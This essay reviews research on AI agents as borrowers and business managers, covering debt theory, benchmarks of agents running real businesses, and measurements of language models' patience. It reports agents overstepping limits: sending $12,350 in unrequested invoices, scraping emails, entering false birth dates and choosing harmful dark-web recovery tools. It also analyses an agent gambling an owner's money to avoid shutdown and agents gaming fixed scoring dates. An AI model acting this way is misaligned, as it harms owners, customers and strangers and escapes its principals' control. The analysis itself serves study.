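The argument holds only if the defaulter has somewhere safe to put its money. Eaton and Gersovitz had pointed out that creditors may confiscate a defaulter's foreign assets, leaving it with gold, which earns no interest. Bulow and Rogoff accept that such sanctions can support debt, but only up to the expected cost of the sanctions, and they argue that a good repayment record adds nothing to that amount. They apply the same reasoning to the suggestion that a default might damage a country's wider reputation and start a trade war, in which case the country could borrow as much as the trade war would cost it.

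*Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) shows another way that debt can survive without sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff assume that the borrower's future income has a finite market value, which rules out covering old debts with new ones for ever. In Hellwig and Lorenzoni's economy, the interest rate is low enough to make repayment worthwhile. But the outcomes are the same as those of a rational bubble, so it seems unwise to count on this when lending to an individual software borrower.

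The experience of defaulting governments lies between the two theories. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) collected data on all 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 emerging and developing economies had issued to private foreign creditors since 1970. Defaulters almost always kept some access to credit, even during the years of default, so lenders don't impose the permanent ban that the simple formula assumes. But defaulters' new borrowing fell by more than half and stayed down for over a decade.

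The length of the ban matters a great deal to patient borrowers and hardly at all to impatient ones. With v at 5 and no collateral, the limits are:

| Agent's δ | Banned for good | Banned for ten periods | Banned for two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 38 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |

The most patient agent can borrow 19 times as much as the least patient under a permanent ban, but only about two and a half times as much under a two-period ban. When bans are short, giving an agent a longer horizon will do little to increase how much it can borrow.

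Lenders also need a reason to carry out the threat to cut off credit. Eaton and colleagues describe a 1977 model by Martin Hellwig in which a borrower with no current income lives on credit until its income rises. If the borrower uses up its credit before then, the lender does better to lend more, because cutting the borrower off guarantees a loss. The borrower foresees this and spends faster. Because the lender expects the borrower to do so, it may refuse to lend at all.

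### Impatient borrowers want more and pay more

A short horizon lowers the amount an agent will repay and raises the amount it wants to borrow. If an agent borrows only to have money sooner, it will accept any interest rate up to its own discount rate. That rate is about 5% for a discount factor of 0.95, 25% for 0.8 and 100% for 0.5. An agent whose objective ends before the due date will accept any rate.

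Charging more for risk therefore tends to leave the lender with the worst applicants. Suppose a lender could earn 5% safely and expects four borrowers in five to repay. It has to charge about 31% to break even, and of these three agents only the one with a factor of 0.5 would still take the loan. Eaton and Gersovitz argue that letting defaulters borrow again at a higher rate doesn't deter default, because a borrower that doesn't intend to pay doesn't care about the rate.

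Lenders have to infer how patient an applicant is. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) models lending to governments, some of which are myopic while others will make sacrifices to keep their access to credit. Lenders can't observe which is which, and a government's attitude changes at random over time, so an old default is weaker evidence than a recent one. An AI agent's attitude could change overnight if its owner swapped the underlying model, and a long repayment record would then be evidence about a borrower that no longer exists.

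How quickly a borrower takes on debt may be a better warning than a later default. Fourakis (2022) fitted a model to data on how countries' credit histories affect the prices they face. In that model, recent defaulters have poor reputations mainly because they ran up debt rapidly beforehand, and the decision to default reveals little new.

Lenders can also let borrowers sort themselves by choosing when to take their money. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models lenders who compete for a borrower whose discount factor is private and random. The borrower signs a contract of at least three periods that binds both sides, so default is impossible. In each period except the last, the borrower learns a new discount factor and then chooses between taking more money now and taking more later.

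The equilibrium contract gives the borrower worse terms if it takes money early. When it signs, the borrower most wants extra money in futures where it turns out to be patient, because it will then value the later periods highly. But the lender can be generous to patient borrowers only if impatient ones don't pretend to be patient, so it deters them by delaying the generous option's payments. In one worked example with three periods, the lender's interest rate is 50% per period, and the borrower's second-period discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. Discounted at the lender's interest rate, the payments the borrower has yet to receive are worth 3.57 if it turns out patient and 3.10 if it turns out impatient, or 13% less. With many possible discount factors, the terms can worsen gradually instead of in one jump.

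Chatterjee and Garrett also consider a borrower that overestimates how patient it will be. In the extreme case, it signs because of the generous delayed option and then takes the early money every time. An owner who overestimates an agent's patience could make the same mistake when signing a credit agreement for it. Heidhues and Kőszegi had earlier concluded that borrowers whose preferences shift towards the present borrow too much and repay too late. But Chatterjee and Garrett's borrower has consistent preferences, and under competition it often gets its money too late. Worse terms therefore don't prove that an impatient borrower has borrowed too much, at least where it can't default.

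### Who owes the money?

When an AI agent borrows, the debtor may be the agent's owner, a company that runs the agent, or, at least nominally, the agent itself. The formula should use that debtor's δ, v and C.

In the most common arrangement, the agent's owner is the debtor. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes several products that let agents buy things for consumers through existing payment networks and bank accounts. If such an agent overspends on a credit card, the cardholder gets the bill. The lender is relying on the cardholder's income and wish to keep borrowing, and the agent's horizon matters only because it can affect how much the agent spends. If a company is the debtor, the lender can claim the company's assets but usually not those of the people behind it, and a company set up to run one agent may own almost nothing.

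When the agent itself is the borrower, most of the reasons people have to repay are missing. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, a companion to Bulow and Rogoff's paper, lists three reasons to repay besides a sense of moral obligation: collateral, reputation and sanctions. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running agents on blockchains, says that agents start with no assets and so couldn't borrow from a lender that requires collateral. It proposes reputation scores instead, based on records of whether an agent finished its tasks on time and followed the rules.

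But under the same proposal, an agent issues its own identity and can trade with it immediately, so a defaulter could come back under a new name. The ban would then last only until the new identity had earned the same credit. If that took two periods, the last column of the table would apply. If the new identity got full credit at once, the unsecured limit would fall to zero.

Asking for more collateral is the obvious response, but it reduces what an agent gains from honest business, because the locked-up money can't earn anything elsewhere. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), on reputation in agent markets without persistent identity, raises the possibility that very high collateral requirements could make cheating more attractive.

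*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval, but that administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. A lender therefore faces the risk that the owner will switch the agent off, which lowers the agent's δ however patient its objective is.

### Agents as borrowers so far

The evidence on AI agents as borrowers is thin, and most of it comes from companies announcing products. *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents*, published by The Paypers, reports that the American company Bank of Bots has made what it calls the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received a digital dollar token in a wallet it controlled. A human operator passed the identity check. The company's chief executive, Adam Wininger,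 said in an announcement published by FF News that other firms were giving agents wallets but not loans. *Agent Credit*, by the developer aaronjmars, also advertises the first credit line for agents, which runs through the lending protocol Aave. Both announcements show that software can take out a loan, but they are not evidence about repayment. The identity check suggests that Bank of Bots wanted to know which human was behind the borrower.

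The best documented default rates from simulations result from the lenders' behaviour rather than the borrower's. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had eight language-model creditors lend to one borrower over seven rounds. The borrower started with little cash, but it had assets that would pay out later. As each debt fell due, its creditor chose between demanding payment and waiting another round. The borrower could have paid everyone if the creditors had waited. It defaulted in 83% of runs across seven models because early demands forced it to sell assets at a discount, which left less for the other creditors.

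The borrower in these runs defaulted without ever deciding to break a promise. It wasn't incompetent or dishonest either, so a lender who took the default as a sign of a short horizon would have been wrong. Fu and colleagues then let the borrower ask its creditors to sign an agreement to wait. Creditors weren't paid for signing and could leave with one round's notice. In the debt game, this worked better than paying creditors to wait or letting them form a committee, though all three arrangements helped.

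*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi et al., 2026) tests language models on 24 games that mix cooperation with conflict. Some of the games are repeated, to test whether a model keeps cooperating over time, much as a borrower has to keep repaying. The main results are combined scores for behaviour, reasoning and communication rather than default rates. Xie and colleagues warn that an agent may cooperate for several rounds and then, at a critical moment, exploit the trust it has earned. A lender should fear the same from an episode-bounded agent with a good credit file.

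Some older evidence comes from trust games, in which one player sends points to another, who decides how much to give back. Sending points is like making a loan with no contract. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard with human players. The models showed some trust and reciprocity that self-interest alone didn't explain, even when the researchers told them to be selfish. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points when the game was repeated, as the theory of exclusion predicts, but Bard did not. Their repayments in the repeated game also differed significantly from people's, so a lender can't assume they repay at human rates. It would be much more useful to give language-model borrowers different horizons, let them default for real gain and count how many repay, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

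## What goes wrong when a short-horizon agent manages money or a business for someone?

The person or firm an agent acts for, which economists call its principal, also gives it a kind of credit. The principal hands over a bank account, a brand and the power to make contracts, and learns later what the agent did with them. A lender can turn down a borrower with a short horizon, but a principal who has deployed a short-horizon agent has already handed over the money and usually has to honor whatever the agent promised to others.

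### Selling next year's losses

Suppose an owner scores its agent on cash on hand at month 12. At the start of the year, the agent sells a customer a two-year guarantee for 6. The expected claims are 2 in the first year and 8 in the second. The sale is therefore expected to add 6 − 2 = 4 to the agent's score by month 12, but to lose the owner 10 − 6 = 4 over the full two years. The agent can make this sale without gambling, lying or miscalculating, because its objective leaves out the second year's claims.

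The agent would gain from selling the guarantee at any price above 2, while the owner needs 10 to break even. It can therefore undercut every competitor that counts both years, and its sales figures will look excellent. The incentive to sell grows as the scoring date approaches. If claims arrive evenly through the first year, a guarantee sold with one month to go lowers the score by only about 0.17 in claims, so nearly all of the price of 6 counts as profit. An agent with no deadline would have to be very impatient to gain from selling at 6, with a discount factor below 0.5 per year if first-year claims are counted in full.

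Some benchmarks also score agents on cash at a fixed date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, ranks models by the bank balance of a simulated vending business after a year. A terminal value that charged the agent 8 for each outstanding guarantee would remove the gain.

The same scoring date discourages spending that pays off later. If a repair costs 3 in month 11 and saves 10 in month 14, the agent will skip it. Company managers face this temptation when their pay or job depends on this year's results. Jeremy Stein's 1989 paper *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* explains why it can persist even when nobody is fooled. In Stein's model, a manager cares about today's share price and can raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, in ways investors can't observe.

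Suppose a firm would earn 100 this year, but its manager can report 110 by putting off maintenance. The delay will cost the firm 13 next year. Investors expect this, so they subtract 10 from whatever the manager reports. A manager who reports 110 gets credit for 100, and one who does the maintenance and reports 100 gets credit for only 90. The manager therefore puts off the maintenance. Investors value the year's earnings correctly, but the firm still loses 3, because it saves 10 this year and pays 13 next year. In a survey of more than 400 executives that John Graham and colleagues published in 2005, over three-quarters said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings.

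An owner who sees only an agent's bank balance is in the position of Stein's investors. Marking down every balance by the usual amount doesn't help, because each extra guarantee the agent sells still raises its score. But a software agent's contracts and messages are usually on record, so its owner may be able to see each sale and count it against the agent's score. Investors can't do this with a manager's private decisions.

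### Bets that usually pay

A longer horizon would stop the agent selling the guarantee, but it wouldn't stop every bad investment. A position might earn 1 in a normal month but have a 2% chance each month of losing 80 instead. On average it loses 0.62 a month (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 80), or about 7.4 a year. An agent that maximises its expected cash will refuse it whether it looks 12 months ahead or only one.

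Yet the position gets through all twelve months without a loss 78% of the time (0.98¹²), and the account then shows a profit of 12. This makes it attractive to an agent whose owner ranks it against others. A rival that earns a safe 0.5 a month ends every year with 6, so the riskier agent beats it in 78% of years. If ten agents hold such positions independently, at least one will almost certainly avoid a loss all year and finish ahead of every careful rival.

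The position also suits an agent that gets a share of profits but bears no losses. If its objective counts 20% of any annual profit and ignores losses, the position is worth about 1.9 a year to the agent. The owner, who pays that share and bears all the losses, is about 9.3 a year worse off.

The horizon still affects a ranked agent somewhat. The chance that the position shows a profit falls to 48% over three years and 30% over five, so a longer scoring period makes the bet a worse way to win. But the agent's impatience isn't the cause of the problem, so giving it a longer-term objective while still ranking it every December would change very little.

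Rankings can also favour risk when no agent is trying to exploit them. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model portfolio managers, covered a period in which a fund tracking the American stock market rose 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak. The agents were fairly careful, and their largest falls were about half the market's, but this caution lowered their returns. The versions with the highest returns had taken the most risk, so an owner who kept only the top performers would be selecting for risk-taking.

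*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem with forecasting contests. Suppose many of the questions depend on who wins an election. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both outcomes and averages them. A forecaster that assumes a particular winner throughout will beat the honest one if it guesses right, but will get many questions wrong if the other candidate wins. It is unclear whether current models do this. The paper's suggested remedies include adjusting scores for risk and testing over several periods, so that one event can't decide the whole contest.

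### Gambling near failure

An agent that is about to fail anyway may take a bet that loses money on average. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The usual example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, some of which made riskier investments after becoming insolvent. The owners kept the association if the investments succeeded, and the deposit insurer paid if they failed.

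An owner can create the same incentive by threatening to shut an agent down. Suppose the owner will switch off any agent with less than 50 in its account at the end of the month, and an agent has 40. It can make a bet with a 30% chance of turning the 40 into 60 and a 70% chance of losing it all. The bet leaves 18 on average, so it costs the owner an average of 22, but it is the agent's only chance of avoiding shutdown.

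Here the patient agent is more dangerous. If the agent survives, it expects to earn the owner 10 in every later period. With an effective discount factor of 0.95, those earnings are worth 190 today, and a 30% chance of them is worth 57. The bet costs only 22, so the agent takes it. With a factor of 0.5, the later earnings are worth 10 and the 30% chance of them is worth 3, so the agent accepts the shutdown and leaves the owner with the 40. A long horizon makes an agent careful while its business is healthy, but gives it a reason to gamble when the business is close to failing.

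Language models can also gamble without any such reason. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) gave LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, $100 to play a simulated slot machine, and varied how much control the model had over its bets.

| Betting rule | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed stake of $70 | 2% |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% |
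| Model picks a new stake every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped at its first loss. When it could choose its stake each round, it played about 16 rounds and chased its losses. The same change raised bankruptcies from 1% to 15% in Gemma, another open model. The models faced no threat of being switched off and could have stopped with money in hand, so this looks like poor judgement rather than a response to incentives. Both models are much weaker than the ones companies now deploy as agents. But an owner faces the same practical danger whatever the cause, because the agent raises its bets just when it has the least to lose.

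In *Claude Coke*, a position paper written at ETH Zurich for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the business they are running starts to lose money. The first phase uses a supply chain to measure how ordinary coordination failures between agents can cause losses. The second examines which tools the agents then call to recover the money. The third tests how readily browser agents complete an illicit purchase when the interface of a simulated checkout obscures what makes it illicit. The study covers 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. In December 2026 the researchers repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two with their trained refusals removed.

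The simulated businesses often went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often they used them. The solutions they found were often harmful, and some involved the dark web. The rate of harmful solutions must depend partly on which tools the simulation provides, so it may differ for an agent managing an ordinary company account.

The trouble in *Claude Coke* starts with incompetence. The agents coordinate badly, and the losses then give them an incentive to misbehave that they didn't have before. An agent at the disguised checkout may have no such incentive and may not recognise what it is buying. Neither problem requires a short horizon, so an owner can't rule them out by choosing a patient agent.

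### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most direct test of agents running businesses for someone else is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), whose results came out on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours from November 30, and Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit.

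| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Each agent started with $1,000, and all 15 businesses lost money. The losses totaled $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

Scoring a business after 77 hours favours doing nothing, because advertising costs money at once, while repeat orders, recommendations and knowledge of which advertisements work mostly come later. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders, who may well need another next month, but MMM-Bench wouldn't count those orders. Its other main product, same-day funeral programmes, brought in $338, more than any other line. The business as a whole lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

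Astra came first by working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, although it still spent $65 per business on advertising. Its reluctance to invest may not reflect a short horizon, because Andon Labs thought Astra had reached its conclusion more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally, in one case when a Santa actor was available in time. A short horizon doesn't explain that mistake, since refusing a sale it could have fulfilled lowers an agent's score on any horizon.

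Fable's results also suggest that competence mattered more than time. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 instead of $698. That would have cut their combined loss from $1,013 to about $70 in the same 77 hours, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. The estimate is rough because it rests on 11 sales, but it suggests that the short period explains fairly little of the loss. To measure the effect of the horizon, someone would have to run the same models for 77 hours and for a year, and tell them in advance how long they had.

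The models also differed in honesty, although they all had the same deadline. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

An earlier test shows how much the rules matter. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum to advertise a résumé service, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. When Qwen 3.8 reached limits on its outgoing email, it sent 50 strangers invoices through a payment company, which delivered them itself. The invoices totalled $12,350 for work the recipients hadn't requested.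 Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices after people complained.

One would expect a short-horizon agent to send invoices like those, because a few recipients might have paid within the 72 hours, while most of the disputes, blocked accounts and damage to the owner's name would have come later. But in its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive and decided that they were "a legitimate sales action", which is bad judgement about what is acceptable rather than a calculation about when the consequences would arrive. Almost all of the agents also slept for most of the run, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row, so they were not trying to earn as much as possible in the time they had. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a 24-hour trial with an existing phone app, the agent gained five users and no new revenue.

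### Managing a portfolio

Researchers have tested language models as investors many times, but they don't seem to have varied when an agent expects to be scored. *PortBench* (2026) tests models in the rising market of 2024 and in three historical periods of stress, for three types of investor. The models make decisions monthly in 2024 and weekly in the periods of stress, so any difference in behaviour could come from the market or from the pace of decisions. It wouldn't show the effect of a longer objective.

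Most tests are also too short to catch a manager that takes hidden risks. Hedge funds commonly test a strategy over at least one full market cycle, with both rising and falling prices, but *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) finds that most studies of language models use much shorter periods. The position that earns 1 a month and occasionally loses 80 would show no loss in 89% of six-month tests.

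Few of these systems have firm limits on such a loss. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined trading agents from academic research and found none with rule-based limits on position size or forced selling after losses. FinMem changes how much risk it takes when its performance declines, but has no set threshold for selling. TradingGroup does have a stop-loss, though, which is a rule for selling once a loss reaches a size that users can configure. A stop-loss helps when losses build up gradually, but it would do little about a sudden loss of 80. Limiting the position's size would work better in that case, since half the position would lose 40.

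Researchers know more about how models treat the client's horizon, meaning how long until the client needs the money. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Llama an investor questionnaire to answer about themselves, and only one of 300 responses named a horizon of less than three years. But *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models advising clients rely mostly on how much risk the client says they want, and largely neglect age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. A client who likes risk but needs a house deposit next year could therefore end up with a portfolio meant for someone retiring in thirty years.

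An earlier audit cited in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that a language model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) is more encouraging. It simulated people who followed a model's advice throughout their lives, and the model recommended holding about 65% in shares on average, with less after the age of about 45. The decline was gentler than in a typical target-date fund, which moves savers into safer assets as retirement approaches. Both findings may hold, since a model could follow the standard rule that older people should hold fewer shares but let a client's stated risk tolerance override it. Such a client needs an adviser that takes their retirement date into account, and lengthening the horizon of the agent's own objective wouldn't make it do that.

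## How patient are current language models?

A lender who wants to cap an agent's credit needs an estimate of its patience. Economists estimate people's patience by repeatedly offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and researchers now give language models such choices. Their estimates range from less patient than people to several times more patient, and one study's estimates for a single model fell both below and above human patience.

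### From choices to a discount curve

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment, made in one week, started at 20 cents and fell by a cent per question to 13. Each model had to name the first question at which it would rather wait. A Grok model switched at 19 cents, so it valued a dollar delayed by three weeks at between 95 cents and a full dollar. A DeepSeek model switched at 14 cents, so it valued the delayed dollar at between 70 and 75 cents.

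Such a list can't distinguish a fairly patient agent from a very patient one. The Grok answer is consistent with any yearly discount factor from 0.41 to 1, and a lender would treat agents at the two ends of that range very differently. Taken literally, the DeepSeek answer means that a dollar next year is worth less than a cent today, but this probably reflects the tiny sums more than the model's patience.

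Asking a model about several delays shows how steeply it discounts money over time. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,100 in one month, $2,200 in a year, $4,600 in three years or $7,000 in five. A hyperbolic curve fits all four answers. Under this curve, a sum *x* delayed by *d* months is worth *x*/(1 + *kd*) now, where a higher *k* means more impatience, and here *k* is 0.1 per month. An exponential curve, which has a constant discount factor, matches the one-year answer if the factor is 0.936 per month, but it then predicts more than $50,000 at five years instead of $7,000.

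| Delay | Model's answer | Hyperbolic curve, *k* = 0.1 | Exponential curve, factor 0.936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,068 |
| 12 months | $2,200 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| 36 months | $4,600 | $4,600 | $10,648 |
| 60 months | $7,000 | $7,000 | $51,536 |

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can sign a contract intending to perform it and then change its mind. Suppose the contract costs the agent $1,000 in month 12 and pays it $1,080 in month 13. At signing, the agent values the cost at $455 and the payment at $470, so it accepts. In month 12, the cost is $1,000 but the agent values the payment at only $982, so it backs out. Its preference reverses two and a half months before the cost falls due. The exponential agent in the table would value the payment at $1,011 in month 12, so it would perform.

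An agent can commit this breach without facing a deadline and without having lied when it signed the agreement. The breach also violates the assumption of stable preferences that Hazard and Singh rely on when they equate patience with trustworthiness.

### Less patient than people, then more

Early models looked impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward regardless of size, and considered size only when both rewards arrived at the same time. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do.

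In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential one fitted them badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a good hyperbolic fit can't show that on its own, because a hyperbolic curve can also describe a very impatient model. With a *k* of 10 per month, for example, a dollar one month away is worth 9 cents now. They left models with inconsistent curves out of the main analysis, so the finding covers only models that had something like a discount curve.

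By 2026 models tested as more patient than people, reversing the earlier result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby. They estimated a discount rate *k* of 0.0016 per day for Claude and Gemini, against about 0.013 for people. At the models' rate, $100 in 30 days is worth $95 now, compared with $72 at the human rate.

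A harder test of two small Qwen models varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the earlier one, until the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025 on the ordinary questionnaire, but the flip points implied an average *k* of 0.076, about 30 times higher. The median, 0.018, was also above the human figure.

That gap is large enough to change a prediction about a deal. Suppose a seller's agent must spend $700 today on a delivery that earns $1,000 next week. Delivering is worthwhile if the agent values next week's dollar at 70 cents or more. For Qwen3-4B, that value is 98 cents based on the questionnaire, 89 cents based on the median flip point and 65 cents based on the average. The model would therefore deliver under the first two figures but not the third.

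Qwen3-4B did worse when asked to reason step by step, with a flip point on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, having earlier cited "potential inflation" as a reason to refuse $85. This looks like a failure of competence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the search only on the Qwen models, so it is unknown whether it would confirm the low estimates for Claude and Gemini.

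### Answers that follow the wording

Any agent that discounts the future should require more compensation for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested this in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. It offered them sums of up to $85 with delays of up to six months, and estimated how often each model would wait for each combination of delay and extra money. Most models, including several that reasoned before answering, did not show the expected pattern. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, which no discount factor below 1 can describe. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, although switching its reasoning on or off changed how much extra money it required.

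Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked bigger commercial models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When they removed the deadline from the question, some models' answers depended on which option came first.

| Model | Chose ten years, six-month option listed first | Chose ten years, ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
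| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Sonnet 4.6 chose to wait 55% of the time, averaged over both orders of the options, but this mostly reflects a habit of picking the second option rather than moderate patience. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 seem to have a real preference for waiting.

Even so, waiting for sums this large doesn't take much patience. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns a return of about 18% a year, so any agent with a yearly discount factor above roughly 0.84 should wait. GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for $300,000 in all of them.

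Instructions and personas affect some models' patience much more than others'. Mazyaki and colleagues told their models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the resulting discount factors. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. None of the other ten shifted nearly as much that way, and GPT-4o discounted more when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. The two responsive models also became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient when given a national disaster scenario, but telling them they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no difference.

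A persona can also backfire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, because heroin patients discount delayed rewards about twice as steeply as other people on the questionnaire. Qwen3-4B became less patient, as intended, but Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step, chose the later reward on 22 of 27 questions and explained that waiting might help its recovery. In another answer, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had sooner.

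### Patience inside the network

If survey answers are this unstable, a model's internal activity may be a better guide. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the model that answers without a separate reasoning phase. In one method, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's choice shifted toward the first's. This method and three others all pointed to layers 17 to 35, and the attention component of layer 24 had an especially strong effect.

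Activity in this region distinguishes between time horizons ranging from seconds to centuries. But at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply, the activity only distinguishes a preference for sooner from a preference for later. This may be why the model so often ignored a stated deadline.

The researchers then changed the model's preference directly by adding a vector to its internal activations. The best setting, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would turn an even choice into a 77% preference for the long term. Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term answers. Open-ended answers also shifted, from dealing with immediate problems to planning strategy. When the vector was slightly stronger, the writing deteriorated.

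In at least one small model, time preference can be located in particular layers and changed by steering. Those layers also carry information about whether an earlier step in a chain of reasoning was wrong, so they are not specific to patience. Nobody tested whether the steered model kept more promises.

A company that holds a model's weights could therefore change the model's patience without changing the prompt, and a buyer who read the prompt would not see the difference. Fine-tuning might also change patience. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) showed that it can give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

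### What can a trading partner infer?

A model that chooses a larger, later payment may be making a correct financial calculation, which doesn't show that it is patient. An agent that can lend and borrow at 5% should wait for the later payment whenever waiting earns more than 5%, however impatient it is, because it can borrow against that payment today. Ross and colleagues make the related point that sensible discounting of money depends on interest rates. In Mazyaki and colleagues' study, only Grok justified its choice with an interest-rate calculation.

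A language model may also be imitating people when it chooses between money now and money later. When Mazyaki and colleagues questioned a DeepSeek model about its choice, it replied that it had no use for money and had modelled how humans commonly decide. That explanation isn't strong evidence, because a model's stated reasoning can contradict its answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B argued for taking $14 today and then answered "later". Still, a model that reproduces typical survey answers would produce a plausible discount curve whatever its objective as a trading agent was.

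An agent's instructions probably matter more than its default patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it had no deadline, but never when it had a deadline of one month to five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a crude cutoff at ten years rather than reasoning about when the money arrives. I think that judgment is too harsh given the results from those deadlines, because the money arrives in exactly ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point.

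The smaller Claude models are better evidence for the cutoff theory. At 20 and 50 years, when both options could pay out in time, they again chose according to the order of the options.

A questionnaire about money could also fail to show that an agent's objective ends at a fixed time. An agent whose owner ranks it every Friday might give patient answers about hypothetical payments five years away, because the questions don't involve the score it is working towards.

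None of these studies gave a model a contract it could profit from breaking, and no published study seems to have compared a model's measured patience with its conduct under one. The closest work on time is *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which infers discount factors from a simulated job search. The model can accept a wage offer or wait for a better one, so a more patient model holds out for higher pay. Its choices in the search were harder to explain by any consistent preference than its choices in a simple game of dividing money. Turning down a job offer doesn't break a promise, so even a reliable estimate of patience from this search wouldn't show how patience affects whether a model keeps a contract.

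Evidence on other preferences gives little reason to assume that models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven models had coherent preferences over outcomes such as government policies, and that a ranking fitted to their choices predicted 94% of further choices. But in *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of what appears to be the same study, one of the researchers says that offering models an outcome they valued highly did not raise their performance above the baseline. The models may already have been doing as well as they could, but if the result holds more widely, the prospect of future orders might not motivate an agent that says it values them.

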